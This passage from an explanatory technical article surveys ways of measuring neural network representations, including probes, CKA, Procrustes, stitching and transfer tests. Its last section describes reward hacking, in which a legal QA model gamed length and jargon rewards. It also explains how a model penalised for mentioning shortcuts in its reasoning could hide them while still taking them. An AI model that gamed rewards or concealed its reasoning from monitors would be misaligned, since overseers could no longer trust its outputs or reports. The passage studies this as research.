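average KL(p ‖ q),

where p is the true probability of each value of the property given the activity, and q is the probability that the decoder assigns. A high reading is therefore good evidence that the information is present, while a low one may just mean that the decoder is poor. The choice of labels matters too, as with the Othello discs that were easier to read as "mine" and "theirs" than as black and white.

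### Tracking information during training

Repeated measurements during training can help show whether a network lost information or never had it. Kleinman and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 to classify CIFAR-10 images only by whether their class number was even or odd. The numbering is arbitrary, so this splits the ten classes into two groups of five that have little in common. As training went on, the researchers used a small nonlinear decoder to measure how much information about the original class was in the last layer.

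With ten equally common classes, knowing the class gives log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information, and knowing only the group gives 1 of those bits. Usable information about the group rose towards 1 bit. Information about the class also rose at first, although the task did not require it. Around the 100th pass through the data it fell, until the decoder could extract no more about the class than the group implied. Accuracy on the even-or-odd task improved throughout.

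The loss occurred only with small batches, of 128 images or fewer, and high learning rates. With an initial learning rate of 0.01, information about the class rose and did not fall again. That network's final accuracy was 95.8%, compared with 96.5% and 96.8% at two higher rates, so accuracy was a poor guide to which networks still had the information. On CIFAR-100, where the network sorted 100 classes into 20 groups of similar things, no rise and fall was visible.

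These results seem to conflict with Yang and colleagues' experiment, in which a ResNet-18 trained on merged CIFAR-10 classes kept the original classes as small clusters. Yang and colleagues merged the classes into five pairs rather than two groups of five, which may have preserved more. Kleinman and colleagues' decoder may also have missed clusters that lay very close together. Their experiment therefore shows that the original classes became harder to extract, but not that the network deleted them.

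Information may help a network learn a task even if the task doesn't need that information in the end. When the CIFAR-100 network spent its first 20 passes learning the 100 classes, its final accuracy on the 20 groups rose from 83.5% to 85.6%. The checkerboard networks did worse after a similar head start on colour, so this benefit depends on the task.

### Similarity scores

A similarity score compares two whole representations, so nobody has to decide in advance which property to look for. The most popular is linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced for comparing neural networks:

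CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖).

X and Y contain the two representations of the same inputs, with one row per input and one column per feature, after subtracting each feature's mean. The double bars mean the square root of the sum of the squared entries. In effect, the formula measures how similar each pair of inputs is in each representation, then compares the two sets of similarities. The score is 1 if the representations differ only by a rotation and an overall change of scale.

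Let a and b be independent, with a mean of zero and a variance of 1. One network represents each input as (10a, b) and another as (10a, 0). Averaged over many inputs, the first representation has variances of 100 and 1, and the second has variances of 100 and 0. The score is

100² / (√(100² + 1²) × 100) = 0.99995.

The second network has lost b completely, so a linear probe for b that was perfect on the first network would be useless on the second, yet the CKA score between them is close to 1. If the first network had used (a, b) instead, deleting b would have lowered the score to 0.71. CKA weights each feature by its variance, which may have little to do with how useful the feature is.

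Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021), in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, found the same weakness in a real language model. They deleted the principal components of BERT's last layer one at a time, starting with the smallest. They counted the change as detectable once the layer's distance from the original exceeded the usual distance between two networks that differ only in their random seed. Meanwhile, they used a linear probe to classify sentences from film reviews as positive or negative. The probe's accuracy was initially 80%, compared with 50% for chance.

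| Measure | Directions deleted before detection | Probe accuracy by then |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 97% | 63% |
| Orthogonal Procrustes | about 85% | 70% |
| Projection-weighted CCA | about 55% | 75% |

The Procrustes measure rotates one representation to bring it as close as possible to the other, then takes the squared distance that remains. Projection-weighted CCA finds pairs of directions, one in each representation, along which the activity is most correlated, and takes a weighted average of the correlations. It detected the deletions earliest, but it was also too sensitive to the random seed. It gave a larger distance between the seventh layers of two BERT models that differed only in their seed than between the seventh layer and any other layer of the same model.

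Procrustes did consistently well in Ding and colleagues' wider tests, but it wouldn't help much in the example with a and b, because the Procrustes distance between (10a, b) and (10a, 0) is only 0.0099 on a scale from 0 to 2. On one set of models, no measure Ding and colleagues tried predicted differences in out-of-distribution performance significantly better than chance.

High similarity scores can also be misleading when models are compared with brains. *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains* (2024) adjusted artificial data to maximise its similarity to neural recordings. The data could score highly without encoding task-relevant information the way the neurons did, especially under CKA. The artificial data matched the recordings' largest direction of variation first, and matched smaller ones much later under CKA than under Procrustes.

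CKA can also fall when nothing important has changed. Suppose a representation has 100 dimensions with a variance of 1 in each, and the first dimension is −1 for every cat and +1 for every dog. If all the dogs move further from the cats along that dimension, a linear classifier separates the two classes at least as easily as before, but the CKA between the old and new representations drops towards 0.1 as the distance grows.

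This follows from a theorem by Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*. They confirmed the effect on a network's representations of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images. When they moved the representations of a group of images without crossing the boundaries between classes, CKA fell almost to zero, although one linear classifier still labelled both versions with more than 90% accuracy. Moving the representation of a single image far enough also changed CKA drastically. They made these changes by hand and note that such shifts do not necessarily occur in many applications.

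CKA is too high when there are few inputs and many features. For two unrelated sets of random numbers with d features each and n inputs, it is about d/(d + n). With 4,096 features, that is 0.98 for 100 inputs and 0.04 for 100,000. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that a corrected version of CKA largely removes this error.

Kornblith and colleagues used linear CKA to argue that the choice of loss function mainly changes the last few layers of an image classifier. Earlier layers had high similarity scores, but those scores could hide a missing low-variance feature. However, fine-tuning nearly eliminated the differences between loss functions, which supports their claim without relying on CKA.

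### Fits to people and brains

Comparisons with people or brains often begin by fitting a weighted sum of the network's features to the data. The fit can amplify a feature that the network barely represents. If the network represents features a and b as (10a, b), the fit can multiply the second number by 10 to give them equal weight. It can't recover b from (10a, 0), so a fitted comparison can reveal that a feature is missing but not that it is unusually weak.

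The fit can also make the wrong model look best. In *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, Avitan and Golan (2025) tested this by comparing 20 vision models using artificial data, so that they knew which model was right. They used a set of 4.5 million human choices in which people saw three photographs of objects and picked the odd one out. A model does the same task by finding the two photographs whose representations are most similar and picking the third.

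1. Fit each model to the human choices by allowing any linear transformation of its features, and add enough randomness to match the variability of people's answers.
2. Pick one fitted model and use it to generate artificial choices.
3. Fit all 20 original models to those choices from scratch.
4. Check whether the model that generated the choices is the best at predicting new ones.

Avitan and Golan ran 600 simulations for each size of dataset. Fitting identified the right model much more often than the 5% expected from picking at random, but still in less than 80% of simulations, even with millions of choices. More data stopped helping, and the mistakes consistently favoured some models over others. They attribute these mistakes mainly to the way fitting changes which images a model represents as similar, and partly to how many dimensions the fitted features vary along.

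The flexibility that causes this problem also helps prediction. In this kind of fit, a model with 2,048 features has about 4.2 million adjustable weights, and the fitted models predicted people's choices better than the unmodified ones. But a small advantage in a fitted score is weak evidence that one model's representation is more humanlike. The simulations also made the task easier by always including the right model among the candidates, whereas in a study of real people or brains, probably none of the models is right. A separate problem is that brain scores can saturate, so that very different models tie.

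### Removing, swapping and stitching

To find out whether a model uses a feature, researchers have to change the feature and watch the output. If a unit vector u is the feature's direction and z is the activity, the simplest way to remove the feature is to replace z with

z − (z · u)u,

which sets the activity along u to zero and leaves everything at right angles to it alone. By removing the S direction from the "short" unit, Chanin and colleagues showed that the model relied on that part of the unit.

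Swapping a feature is often more informative because it tests whether the model gives a particular new answer, not just a worse one. When Beckmann and colleagues replaced the taxi's position in the random-walk model with another, the model usually chose a turn that was correct for the new position, which random damage would rarely cause.

A negative result is less conclusive. If a model stores b in two units and outputs the larger of the two, removing either one changes nothing, even though the output is always b. Removing one feature can also damage another. If their directions have a cosine similarity of 0.5, the remaining feature loses its component along the removed direction and keeps only 87% of its length. The usual control is to remove random directions, but these should carry about as much activity as the direction being tested, which may not have been true in Nadaf's experiment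 on harmful characters.

A large internal change does not mean that the changed part matters for the output. *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026) uses CKA to compare four models before and after fine-tuning and finds the largest changes in the later layers. It separately identifies the components that matter for the output.

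Stitching tests whether one network can use another's representation. Researchers take the early layers of network A and the late layers of network B, freeze both, and train a simple layer to join them. If the combined network performs about as well as B, A's representation contains what B's late layers need, in a form the joining layer can translate.

Stitching A's early layers to B's later layers detects only losses that affect B's task. If A keeps only a, while B represents both a and b but only has to report a, the stitched network works perfectly even though b is missing. The joining layer must also be simple, or it may compute something that A's layers did not.

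Stitching is a more demanding test when it uses images that A represents identically. The stitched network must give two such images the same output, so if B alone gives them different outputs, A has lost a distinction that B uses. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) compared stitching with CKA on CIFAR-10 and 100 ImageNet classes, using images altered so that A represents them as it does the ordinary test images. On these images, the two measures could disagree considerably. CKA compares how the networks arrange the images, while stitching measures whether B's later layers still work when given A's representations.

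### Batteries of held-out tasks

The most direct way to find out whether a representation supports other tasks is to try them. This takes a lot of labelled data and many training runs. Kornblith and colleagues compared nine losses, with eight networks for each, on eight datasets, which required 576 linear classifiers. Their fine-tuning comparison used three networks for each loss, which added 216 runs, and they had to tune the settings for each loss and dataset. Measuring a language model's KL divergence from the original model takes less work because it needs only data from the new task, but it predicts forgetting well only in some comparisons.

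The result of a transfer test depends on which tasks the researchers include. If Kornblith and colleagues had tested only Pets, they would have concluded that label smoothing improved transfer and that cosine softmax did little harm.

The choice of classifier also affects which features score higher. On bird species, softmax features scored 55.4% with a linear classifier, and label-smoothed features scored 53.6%. With a classifier that labels each image according to the most similar training images, softmax features scored 38.4% and label-smoothed features 39.2%.

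Testing on random tasks makes the results depend less on which tasks researchers choose. The inductive bias probe trains a model on many arbitrary functions of the world's state, but researchers still have to specify what the states are. They can measure absorption in a sparse autoencoder only for a property whose true value they know, such as a word's first letter. A set of tests can't cover a use that nobody has thought of, and adding more tasks of the same kind does little to help.

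### When a test becomes a target

All these tests become less reliable if training rewards passing them. Davari and colleagues trained a network to produce chosen patterns of CKA scores between its layers while keeping its outputs the same. Charts of the scores resembled a Christmas tree, a goblin and a carrot, yet accuracy fell from 85.9% to 85.3% at worst. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports a similar failure in an attempt to make language models work differently from one another. Training lowered the CKA between their representations but hardly changed their predictions.

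A test can fail this way even if nobody trains on it directly. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained an 8-billion-parameter language model to answer yes-or-no legal questions, but rewarded only citation count, amount of legal jargon and response length. Accuracy fell from 50% to 7.2%, mainly because the share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 10.9%.

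The researchers had designed a diagnostic to detect such gaming by scoring how lawyerly a response looks. It used the same three features as the reward and depended almost entirely on length. Before training, scores on a set of 84 questions ranged from 0.44 to 0.99. After training, nearly every response scored close to 0.99, so the score could no longer distinguish good responses from bad ones. Counting how many responses contained an answer, which the reward did not measure, exposed the problem.

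The study used one model and one random seed, and limited responses to 256 tokens. The model had to put its answer last, so many answers may have been missing because the response reached the limit first. The diagnostic would have failed whether or not this happened, because the reward increased the same features that the diagnostic measured.

Developers monitor a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but this test could also miss problems. If training penalises a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model could learn to stop mentioning shortcuts while still taking them. Anyone who judged it only by its reasoning would wrongly conclude that it had improved.

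A test should therefore be independent of the training signal. It should share no features with the reward, and its results should not feed back into training. Google's safety report on one of its language models, quoted by thezvi in *Gemini 4 Argon*, describes a partial separation. The company avoids training against its monitors or using their outputs as a training signal, but it uses what they find to fix flaws in its training environments. thezvi thinks this has not put enough pressure on models to make their reasoning much harder to monitor, though indirect pressure may be one reason monitoring is getting harder.
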